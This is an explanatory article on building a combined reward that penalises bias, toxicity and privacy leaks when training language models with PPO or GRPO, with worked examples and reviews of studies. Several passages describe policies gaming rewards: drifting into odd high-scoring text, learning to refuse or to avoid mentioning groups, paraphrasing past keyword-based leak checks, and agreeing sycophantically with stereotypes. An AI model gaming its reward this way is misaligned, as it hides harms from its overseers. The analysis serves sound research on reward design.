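# Combining bias, toxicity and privacy penalties in one reward for language models

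## What is a combined penalty reward, and why use one?

A combined penalty reward is a number that engineers use to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is a score for how helpful a piece of text is, minus a penalty for each harm that the engineers have chosen to measure in it. Engineers concerned about bias, toxicity and privacy would subtract three penalties. Bias here means stereotypes about a group of people, or unequal treatment of its members. Toxicity means insulting, threatening or otherwise offensive language. A privacy leak is the disclosure of details that identify a living person, such as a name with a phone number.

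The combined reward is used in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system makes attempts, gets a score for each one and shifts towards whatever scored well. A penalty's effect depends on how the training method uses the score.

### How a score changes a language model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard training loop. The training software takes a prompt from a dataset, and the language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each one at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A scoring function turns the finished reply into one number, the reward. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the loop repeats with the next prompts. Researchers call the language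 model in this loop a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply a probability.

In the standard set-up for training a chatbot with reinforcement learning, a reply has no effect on the next prompt. Outside language, actions usually do affect what comes next. In one of Lambert's examples, a thermostat switches the heater on, which changes the room's temperature and therefore what the thermostat should do next. The chatbot also receives only one reward, for the reply as a whole. If a reply contains three useful sentences and then somebody's home address, the address lowers the score of all four sentences, and the single number doesn't show which sentence caused the penalty.

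In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scoring function is a reward model, which engineers train on human judgements. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen reply a higher score than the rejected one. The usual training rule turns a pair of scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer reply 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

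Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A gap of 1 between them stands for a preference of about 73%.

A reward model only approximates what people like, and a policy in training can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Most implementations therefore add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The software keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, computes how probable the policy and the frozen copy each make the reply that the policy has just written, and charges for the difference between the logarithms:

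KL penalty = β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y the reply, π the policy's probability, π_ref the starting model's probability, and β a factor that the designer sets. If training makes a reply twenty times as probable as it was at the start, the difference between the logarithms is about 3, and with β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.15. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model whether or not that model's behavior is harmful, so a strong penalty can slow the removal of bias as well as the drift into nonsense.

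The classic algorithm for the update is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Alongside the policy, PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. Subtracting that prediction from the reward the reply actually earned gives the advantage, which measures how much better the reply did than expected. A positive advantage makes the reply's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. The software commonly takes one to four update steps on the same batch of replies, so PPO also tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the batch. PPO maximises min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where A is the advantage and "clip" holds the ratio between the two bounds. With ε at 0.2, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it is 20% more probable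 than it was in the batch, and stops pushing down that of a token with a negative advantage once it is 20% less probable. This limits how far one unusual batch can shift the model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value function, which saves the memory that another large network would use. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. GRPO uses the same clipping as PPO, but it normally puts the KL penalty directly into the training objective, whereas PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward. When a reward combines several parts, a reply gains probability if its total is above the group's average, however high or low that average is. If all the replies in a group score nearly alike, dividing by the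 small standard deviation can make their advantages as large as those in a group whose rewards differ widely.

### Four scores in one number

PPO and GRPO both work from one reward per reply. A designer who cares about four things has to squeeze them into one number, and the name for doing so is scalarisation. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

reward = helpfulness − w_b · bias − w_t · toxicity − w_p · leak

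Each w is a weight that sets how much one unit of that harm lowers the reward. Multi-objective versions of RLHF do much the same with several reward models. They combine the models by linear scalarisation, as *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work, and otherwise keep the standard procedure.

Suppose that every score runs from 0 to 1, and take a reply that scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.1 for bias, 0.05 for toxicity and 0.5 for leakage. It might be an answer that gives a customer what they wanted along with part of somebody else's address. With weights of 1 on bias, 1 on toxicity and 2 on leakage, the reply earns

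0.8 − (1 × 0.1) − (1 × 0.05) − (2 × 0.5) = −0.35

A flat refusal gives no help and does none of the three harms, so it earns 0 and beats the leaking reply. Now lower the privacy weight to 0.5:

0.8 − (1 × 0.1) − (1 × 0.05) − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40

This time, the same reply with the same leak scores higher than the refusal. The ranking switches at a privacy weight of 1.3, where the penalty for the leak equals the 0.65 that remains after the other two penalties. That threshold reflects how helpful this particular reply is rather than any privacy standard, so the same leak in a more helpful reply would still score higher than the refusal at a somewhat higher weight. *PrivAct* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to protect privacy, makes this criticism of scalarised rewards in general, arguing that they encourage small leaks in exchange for large gains in helpfulness.

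Another reply may be better than a refusal. Suppose a third reply avoids the leak by leaving out the address, which makes it slightly less helpful, at 0.6, with the same bias and toxicity. It earns 0.45 under either weight, the highest reward of the three. If these three replies formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be as follows.

| Reply | Reward at w_p = 2 | Advantage at w_p = 2 | Reward at w_p = 0.5 | Advantage at w_p = 0.5 |
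|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, with leak | −0.35 | −1.17 | 0.40 | +0.58 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Less helpful, no leak | 0.45 | +1.27 | 0.45 | +0.83 |

At the lower weight, the update pushes the policy towards both the careful reply and the leaking one, since both beat the group's average. The higher weight ranks the replies correctly, provided the policy writes the careful one. If the group doesn't include that reply, only the refusal has a positive advantage, so the policy moves towards refusing, which is an easy way to score well.

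### What training on general preferences does to the three harms

A combined penalty would be unnecessary if an ordinary reward model already discouraged bias, toxicity and privacy leaks. People who compare two replies presumably dislike insults and leaks, and the reward model might learn those dislikes from their choices. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested this in *More RLHF, More Trust?*.

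Li and colleagues trained four open models, Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 pairs of replies from the AI company Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, with one reply in each pair marked as preferred. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the preferred replies. They then continued training in two separate ways, one using PPO with a reward model and the other using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from the pairs without a separate reward model. They point out that popular preference datasets of this kind make no explicit provision for harms such as bias or leakage.

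The researchers tested toxicity with about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive continuations. Each model completed every opening five times. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, scored the completions, and only the most toxic of the five counted. For bias, the researchers showed the models 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups and counted how often a model agreed. For privacy, they gave a model a piece of personal information, told it to keep the information private, and then asked for it. They used 1,800 such prompts, covering 18 kinds of information.

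On average across the four models and both algorithms, stereotypical bias rose by 150% and privacy leakage by 12%, while toxicity barely changed. Results improved by 31% on a test of machine ethics, in which a model must say whether an act is morally wrong. At least the bias and ethics percentages are relative changes. The models failed to recognise 56.8% of the wrong acts before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The bias score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8.

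The training data provides a plausible explanation for the toxicity results. The preferred replies were less toxic than the rejected ones, but 5.7% of them still scored above 0.5 on the detector, compared with 8.6% of the rejected replies. According to the researchers, imitating the preferred replies made the models slightly more toxic, and the later comparison with rejected replies made them slightly less toxic again.

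The 150% is the most striking of these numbers and also the least reliable. Every bias item is a stereotype, so the biased answer is always "Yes". All 983 ethics items describe a wrong act, so the correct answer is always "Yes" there too. A model that had only become more likely to answer "Yes" to any question would look more biased on the first test and more ethical on the second, which is the pattern in the results. Neither test includes items that could distinguish this tendency from a real change in bias or ethics, such as innocent acts that a model should judge acceptable. Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, explains the bias result, but they treat the ethics result as a real gain. A general drift towards "Yes" may not fully explain the results, since agreement with stereotypes rose by more than 40 percentage points while ethics failures fell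 by fewer than 20. But the two sets of questions differ so much that this gap is only weak evidence of another cause.

The evidence still supports only a narrower claim, that after this training the models agreed more often with stereotypes presented to them. That agreement is worth penalising whatever the cause, since a user who asks whether an insulting claim about a group is true may well get a yes. But it is not evidence that the models had begun to produce stereotypes unprompted, or that they would rank job applicants from different groups differently.

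The privacy test also has a weakness. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the system's instructions mark phone numbers as private, but the user supplies a list of phone numbers and then asks for one of them. A model that answers breaks an instruction but reveals nothing new to the user. The 12% therefore measures how readily the model complies with a request despite a privacy rule, which is related to leaking a stranger's details but not quite the same.

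The study is also limited to models with at most 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, because earlier research found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy in these respects, but they did not test this. Leading models also now go through many more rounds of training than the two stages used here, as Lambert describes, so an average over small models trained with one simple recipe is a poor guide to the size of any effect in leading models.

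The stage at which each harm grew may matter more for reward design than the totals. Most of the rise in bias came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was used, so a bias penalty would have to repair damage from an earlier stage. The rise in leakage came mainly from PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues think the preference comparisons made the models more likely to do what the user had just asked, without improving their grasp of why privacy matters. A leak penalty would apply in that same stage and directly counter the pressure that seems to have caused the problem, so in this respect the case for a separate penalty is stronger for privacy than for bias. Li and colleagues never trained a model with separate penalties, so the case for trying them rests on the failure of the alternative, not on evidence that they work.

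Separate scores also have practical benefits. A comparison between two replies records which one somebody preferred, but not why. With separate scores, an engineer can see during training that the model is leaking more private information even as it becomes more helpful, and can weight privacy more heavily for a hospital's assistant than for a program that drafts fiction.

### How many published rewards contain all three penalties

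No well-documented published reward appears to subtract separate penalties for bias, toxicity and privacy leakage, though a company may use one internally without saying so. In the public literature, the three-penalty formula is therefore an idealised case, and evidence about how it would behave has to come from rewards that penalise fewer harms.

Most of those deal with a single harm. The detoxification experiment in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) uses a reward of 1 minus the toxicity score of the whole reply, and compares it with a version that scores each sentence by how much toxicity it adds. The sentence-level version reached lower toxicity in fewer training steps, which supports the concern about giving a whole reply a single score. *Privacy-R1* (2025) starts with a score for doing the task and subtracts a weighted penalty for the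 personal information that reaches an outside model. A reward with many terms can still address only one harm. *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (Deng and Ji, 2025) combines six components, but five concern the quality of the text, such as its relevance, length and fluency, and only the fairness term concerns a harm.

*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) addresses both toxicity and bias. Earlier detoxification methods had made language models worse at covering topics related to marginalised groups, so the researchers used a toxicity reward model designed to be less prejudiced against those groups. They treated bias as a flaw in the reward model, which they tried to reduce before using it, and did not penalise the language model separately for stereotypes.

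Newer work does not clearly address more harms at once. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (November 2026) still tests its method on pairs of objectives: helpfulness with harmlessness, correct mathematics with following format instructions, and rewriting a comment faithfully with removing clues to its author's age or occupation.

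*Safe RLHF* (2023) comes closest to covering all three harms in one training signal. Its 14 harm categories include hate speech and offensive language, discrimination and stereotypes, and violations of privacy. It reduces the annotators' judgments to a single label, which is "safe" only if the reply falls into none of the 14 categories. A stereotype and a leaked address have the same effect on that label, so the designer cannot raise the weight on privacy alone.

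## How are bias, toxicity and privacy turned into scores?

Each penalty in a combined reward depends on a program that scores the model's replies. For toxicity that program is usually a classifier, and for privacy it is often a search for personal details such as names and phone numbers. Bias is harder to score, because a model can treat two groups unequally without writing an objectionable sentence. Scoring errors matter more in training than in ordinary measurement, because training adjusts the model to fit the scores, including the wrong ones.

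### Toxicity

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled. The standard choice has been Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. It scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one uncivil or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. Separate scores cover attributes such as threats, insults and attacks on identity. Detoxify is an open alternative. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used it to score each sentence of training text, with a reward equal to minus the probability of toxicity. They were pretraining small models, or training them from scratch to predict text, but the same number would work as a penalty in reinforcement learning.

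*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective and describes flaws, several of which would also affect a reward based on its scores. The score reflects the classifier's confidence rather than the severity of the text, on a scale that Jigsaw set using a half-toxic, half-harmless dataset. A mild but obvious insult can therefore outscore a veiled threat, yet a weighted sum penalizes a score of 0.8 twice as heavily as one of 0.4. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation omits, so an insult at the end of a long reply would go unpenalized. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), in its review of the field, repeats the common criticism that Perspective relies too much on surface features such as swear words.

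Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every update. When other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of about 100,000 sentence openings, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues note that this cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. An engineer who kept the same toxicity weight through such an update could have ended up with a much weaker penalty.

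A model's overall toxicity score can be the mean of its replies' scores, but many papers instead report the expected maximum toxicity. To compute it, researchers have the model continue each prompt 20 times, take the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and average these over all prompts. A companion measure, the toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 20 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

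The mean and maximum toxicity scores can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A scores 0.10 on all 20 continuations of a prompt, while model B scores 0.05 on 19 of them and 0.95 on the last. B has a lower mean (0.095 against 0.10) but a higher maximum (0.95 against 0.10). Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so a penalty proportional to toxicity would slightly favour B, even if the engineers planned to report the maximum.

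The maximum also grows with the number of attempts. If 1% of a model's continuations are toxic, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 20 is toxic is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With five attempts, the number Li and colleagues used in their toxicity test, it is about 5%. Figures from papers that use different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable.

### When the classifier reacts to a group's name

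In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. This is probably because abusive comments mention some groups often, so a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) gives a newer example from Perspective, which scored a factual-sounding sentence about arrest statistics for black people at 0.51 for "identity attack". Dialect can have a similar effect. In the tests in *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than those in standard American English at almost every threshold.

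An error of this kind in a reward trains the policy to avoid the subject. If every sentence about gay people carries a small penalty, the policy can score higher by leaving them out. Earlier detoxification methods had this side effect, and *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* proposed a better classifier to prevent it. The method, Reinforce-Detoxify, dates from 2022 and uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

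The researchers trained one network on six tasks at once, using about 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw. One task was to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and another was to name the type of toxicity. The other four were to identify the genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations that a comment mentions. Training on all six together presumably encourages the network to represent "mentions Muslims" separately from "is toxic". Only the toxic-or-harmless output goes into the reward, along with a KL penalty, and PPO then trains the policy on that reward.

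On toxic prompts, the expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.17. Before training, 44.7% of prompts about African Americans and 37.4% of prompts about European Americans led to at least one toxic continuation out of 20 generated. Afterwards, both figures were about 1.8%.

Those results don't establish that the identity tasks caused the improvement. Adding the five extra tasks raised the classifier's precision, the share of flagged comments that really were toxic, from 0.83 to 0.89, and its recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, from 0.71 to 0.90. But the researchers didn't report false-positive rates for separate groups, even though they set out to reduce those errors. They also didn't train a policy with the single-task classifier, so PPO with an ordinary toxicity reward might have done nearly as well. Perspective supplied the final toxicity scores, and a policy that avoided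 discussing a group would do well on those. Training may also have damaged the text generated from religious prompts, where perplexity, a measure of how unlikely text is under a language model, rose from 71 to 95. For most other groups, perplexity stayed close to its original level or fell.

By 2026 engineers could ask a large language model whether a text is hateful, and this method shows a different pattern of error. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four such classifiers in September 2026. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test suite, and filled each with the names of seven groups, so that only the group changed. All four classifiers had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, and the differences between groups in the false-positive rate mostly disappeared. The gaps in the full suite came from reclaimed slurs, which are insulting words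 that members of a group use about themselves. The suite contains these for only some groups, so the shared templates leave them out.

Classifiers, however, missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. The classifiers' written explanations may help explain it. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, its explanation described the sentence as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but for at least one other group in the same template it cited the group's protected status. "I really can't stand women like you" could be a remark about one person, but so could the same sentence about Muslims. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is less ambiguous.

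Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. It also made one classifier worse at detecting hatred of immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention. Writing a definition into a scoring prompt can therefore weaken detection for one group without improving it for another. Wang and Song tested hate speech rather than toxicity in general, and they used short template sentences, so the size of the gap in ordinary chatbot replies is uncertain. Still, replacing an old classifier with a language model seems to reduce the penalty on harmless mentions more reliably than it catches insults.

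### Bias in one reply and bias across replies

The simplest bias score works like a toxicity score. A classifier takes a reply and outputs the probability that it is neutral, as in the fairness term of Deng and Ji's six-part reward. This can catch an openly stereotyped sentence. But unequal treatment often depends on who gets which reply, and a classifier that scores one reply at a time can't detect that.

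A model that screens job applications might read 100 applications with men's names, then the same 100 with women's names, and recommend interviews for 60 of the men and 45 of the women. If every reply were polite and gave a sensible reason from the application, the classifier would rate each one neutral and the bias penalty would be close to zero. Finding the gap of 15 percentage points requires comparing the number of recommendations for each group.

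Demographic parity is the requirement that both groups receive the favourable outcome at the same rate, and this model fails it. The requirement ignores differences between the applicants themselves. Suppose now that the job needs a driving licence and that the two groups of applicants differ:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a licence | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, recommended | 54 (90%) | 27 (90%) |
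| Applicants without a licence | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, recommended | 4 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| All recommended, out of 100 | 58 | 34 |

The gap in overall rates has grown to 24 points, but the model recommends men and women with a licence at equal rates, and does the same for men and women without one. This satisfies equalised odds, which requires equal rates among people who deserve the same outcome. A penalty based on demographic parity would push the model to recommend more unlicensed women or fewer licensed men. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the licence is a fair requirement, which can't be calculated with a formula.

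A counterfactual comparison avoids some of this difficulty. The designer changes only the name on an application and checks whether the model's recommendation changes. A language model picks its words partly at random, so one changed answer proves little, and the designer has to run both versions several times. The method works only where the applicant's group is easy to change. Changing a first name is simple, but changing an applicant's religion might mean changing their school, volunteering and the languages they speak.

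Group measures are hard to use in a training loop that needs a reward for each reply. If the designer computes the gap over a batch and subtracts it from every reply's reward, the penalty has no effect under GRPO, because each reply's reward and the average for its group of replies fall by the same amount, leaving the advantages unchanged. The designer has to penalize particular replies instead, such as those to the man's and the woman's versions of an application when the two recommendations differ. The designer must also choose which of the two to penalize. If the model recommends the man and rejects the woman, changing either reply would close the gap.

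Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, apply the group measures at an earlier stage, to the reward model. Their method, FARO, uses ordinary preference pairs, but each pair also carries a sensitive attribute, such as gender, which should not affect the reward model's accuracy. FARO takes the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice in each pair, averages these probabilities within each group and limits the difference:

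|average for group i − average for group j| ≤ γ

This is the demographic-parity version, where γ is the largest gap that the designer will tolerate. The equalised-odds version compares groups separately on pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly, whereas the usual definition sorts cases by the true answer. The counterfactual version compares groups that share another attribute, such as age. Despite what "counterfactual" suggests, it doesn't swap names in prompts. The training software learns how heavily to weight each limit. It compares every group with a single reference group, which saves computation but loosens the guarantee. If two groups can each differ from the reference by up to 0.05, they can differ from each other by up to 0.10.

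FARO equalises how strongly the reward model agrees with human choices in each group, but this doesn't guarantee that the replies treat groups equally. If people in every group slightly prefer a stereotyped answer about nurses, a reward model can learn the stereotype equally well from all of them and pass the test.

The experiments suggest some practical benefit. Choi and colleagues tested three small open models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. In many of them, the text gives too little information to decide between two people, so the right answer is "unknown". With the demographic-parity version, the bias score on such questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2b, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on the same questions fell by less than a point for Gemma and rose for the other two. The equalised-odds version lowered the bias scores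 much less, to 13.0, 10.9 and 10.9.

The starting figures, however, come from the original language models, with Gemma's taken from previously reported scores. The comparison includes no ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs, so it cannot separate the effect of the fairness limits from that of reward training in general. The BBQ answers were the options with the highest reward, so these results describe the scorer rather than a policy trained on its scores.

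Choi and colleagues present a theorem that a policy trained on the fair reward is at most slightly less fair than one trained on the ordinary reward. They also show that training can worsen fairness by at most the square root of twice the KL divergence from the starting model. This second result is of little use in practice, because a gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1 and the bound reaches 1 at a divergence of 0.5. Reinforce-Detoxify, for comparison, aimed for a divergence of 18.

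### Privacy

Korbak and colleagues scored privacy by counting the items that a program called Scrubadub flagged in a text. Scrubadub finds email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers, dates of birth and similar details by their patterns, and uses a small language model to find the names of people, places and organisations. The reward was minus the number of flagged items divided by the number of characters. One phone number in a 200-character reply therefore lowers the reward by 0.005. If helpfulness is scored from 0 to 1, the privacy weight would have to be 100 for that leak to subtract half a point. The same phone number in a 400-character reply gets half the penalty, although its owner loses just as much privacy.

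Counting also fails to distinguish personal information from private information. It could penalise "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" twice, for a person and a place, but would probably not penalise "My neighbour's eldest daughter is pregnant", which contains no name or number. Korbak and colleagues tested toxicity and personal information as separate tasks, each with its own reward, so they did not test how the two would interact in one sum. They also measured success with the same programs that had supplied the rewards, so the evaluation missed whatever Scrubadub had missed in training.

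A designer can instead list the private items in advance and measure the share that a reply exposes. This suits an AI agent that can read someone's files and has to send a message on their behalf. The designer can also square the share, which penalizes small leaks lightly and large ones heavily. Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult, because a fact that is appropriate in one message may breach privacy in another.

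Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. In an example from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, an AI assistant arranges a visit to the doctor for its user. The clinic needs to know who is coming and which past health problems matter for the visit, but the assistant should hold back insurance details that the clinic has no use for. A pattern search can't make that distinction because it detects only the type of information.

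Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, turned the theory into a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation with a chapter on the method, gives the details. GPT-4 wrote several hundred small scenarios, each with a task, some items of information that the task requires and some that would be inappropriate to share. The policy first reasons about which items to share, then writes its message, and GRPO trains it on this reward:

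reward = (required items included ÷ all required items) − (restricted items included ÷ all restricted items)

A message in the wrong format gets a score of −1. The program finds the items by matching keywords, so the policy is not given the labels and has to learn what is appropriate without them.

One of the scenarios requires a name, an event date and the number of guests, and restricts financial details and medical history. A message with all three required items and the medical history scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, which is lower than the 2/3 for a message that omits the number of guests and leaks nothing. If the scenario had ten restricted items instead of two, the message with the medical history would score 0.9, well above 2/3. The penalty for a leak therefore depends on how many items are restricted, and it is the same for medical history as for any other restricted item.

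Training on only 590 scenarios raised the share of Mistral-7B's messages that contained no restricted item from 38.8% to 89.1% on held-out scenarios, and the share that contained every required item from 67.3% to 82.8%. Qwen2.5-14B also included restricted items less often after training, but the share of its messages that contained every required item fell from 67.2% to 64.1%.

The training also carried over to PrivacyLens, a benchmark with longer and more realistic agent tasks, in which a separate model judges leaks and helpfulness. Microsoft reports that Mistral-7B's leakage rate fell from 47.9% to 31.1%, with no loss of helpfulness. Prompting the untrained model to reason about contextual integrity reduced leakage to 28.8%, but helpfulness dropped from 1.78 to 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Llama-3.1-8B's overall leakage rate barely changed, from 18.2% to 18.5%. Many of its messages were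 too unhelpful to leak much, but among the helpful ones, leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

Because the reward relies on keyword matching, a message that replaces "diabetes" with "needs insulin every day" may reveal the same fact without a penalty. The dissertation describes the reward as simple and auditable but coarse, and suggests replacing it with a trained reward model or a language-model judge. The training scenarios also used GPT-4's judgments of which items were appropriate, so the policy learned GPT-4's version of social norms, which people might dispute.

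As with toxicity, even an accurate score for each reply can understate the risk to a person whose information an agent handles all day, because a low average rate of violations per reply can still mean a high chance of one eventually. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) found that violations by OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks went from 1 to 40, and to 25.1% when each prompt ran five times. The model leaked different details on different runs.

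None of these scores has much to do with differential privacy, a term that often appears in the same discussions. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the training process. It limits how much the finished model can depend on any one person's data. In its basic form, if D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in that person's records, then for every set S of possible trained models

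P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Engineers usually achieve a slightly weaker form of this by limiting the influence of each training example and adding random noise to the updates. The guarantee covers what the model learned from its training data. It doesn't stop a model from forwarding a medical record that it has just read in a user's inbox. A leak penalty discourages exactly that, but it cannot guarantee that the model has forgotten a phone number it saw in training.

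### What reward models already favour

The reward combines the three penalties with a helpfulness score, which usually comes from a reward model and can itself be biased. Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to adopt a particular group's views was not enough to correct this.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026; first released in May 2026 as *Misaligned by Reward*) tested 27 reward models. One test used StereoSet, which pairs a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation of the same text, both of which make sense. Skywork-8B, a leading open reward model, had opposite tendencies on different topics, which cancelled out in the average. It scored the stereotyped version higher in about 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about professions,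 but the anti-stereotyped version higher in about 57% of the pairs about race and 60% of those about religion. Across all pairs, it scored the stereotyped version higher about 51% of the time, which looks almost perfectly neutral. The religion result is based on only 78 pairs and could be chance, but the pattern for gender is widespread. Of the 16 models in the study built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse.

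A designer who tracks a single bias score could miss all of this, and the score also depends on which test is used. ArmoRM-8B showed no gender bias on WinoGender, which compares male and female versions of sentences about occupations. Yet on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models' general quality, were closely related to performance on safety and moral judgement but unrelated to the size of the gender bias on WinoGender.

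A model that avoids stereotypes can also favour irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, the only one of the five models that clearly favoured anti-stereotypes overall, ranked an irrelevant sentence above a fitting but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. A policy trained on such scores might learn to change the subject. The ranking result is fragile, however, since an explicit instruction to continue the text reversed it.

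Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored existing text and trained no policies, so they did not measure how much of this bias would reach a chatbot's replies. To the extent that it does, part of any bias penalty only offsets the bias in the helpfulness score. If the reward model gives a stereotyped reply an extra 0.1, the first 0.1 of the weighted penalty only makes that reply's score equal to the unstereotyped one's.

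## How are the scores combined into one reward?

Once each harm has a score, the designer has to decide how much a good score on one measure can make up for a bad score on another. A weighted sum lets one score offset another at a fixed rate. Other formulas require a larger gain to offset each further drop in a score, or allow no offset once a score falls below some level. A few methods compute the rate from data.

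### Weighted sums

The six-part reward that Deng and Ji built is a weighted sum whose weights change during training. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to avoid prejudice about regions, ethnic groups and occupations in China, using English prompts that other language models had written. Fairness is the classifier's probability that a reply is neutral, and the other five components make up a score for the form of the text:

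form = 0.30 · relevance + 0.25 · length + 0.20 · originality + 0.15 · fluency + 0.10 · non-repetition

Each score runs from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how close the reply is in meaning to the prompt. A policy could score well on relevance by repeating the prompt, so originality falls as the reply shares more words with it. The length score falls as the reply departs from a target length, and also if the reply seems to break off early. To judge that, the software uses a small language model to predict what comes next. If many continuations are about equally likely, the reply has probably reached a natural end. Deng and Ji prefer this to checking for a full stop, which a policy could put anywhere. Fluency depends on the probability a language model assigns to the text, and non-repetition falls as the share of repeated three-word sequences rises.

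The full reward is a weighted average of fairness and form:

reward = (w_fair · fairness + w_form · form) / (w_fair + w_form)

A smooth but mildly stereotyped reply might score 0.4 for fairness. If it scores 0.9 on relevance, originality and fluency, 0.8 on length and 1 on non-repetition, its combined score for form is 0.885. Its reward at the start of training is then (0.6 × 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.885) / 1.8 = 0.72. The table compares it with a neutral but clumsy reply that scores 0.9 for fairness and 0.56 for form.

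| Stage of training | w_form | w_fair | Smooth, stereotyped reply | Clumsy, neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Middle 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Last 30% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Early in training, the stereotyped reply gets a higher reward than the other reply, but by the end it gets a much lower one, although neither reply has changed. The aim is presumably to teach the policy to write acceptable answers before pushing it to write fair ones.

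The schedule probably matters less than it seems from the table. Deng and Ji's classifier labeled 99.7% of its validation examples correctly, and a classifier that accurate tends to give scores close to 0 or 1. When two replies differ by a full point in fairness, a higher form score can't make up the difference after the first stage, because form scores also differ by at most one point and have no more weight than fairness. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1 but doesn't affect training, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation anyway.

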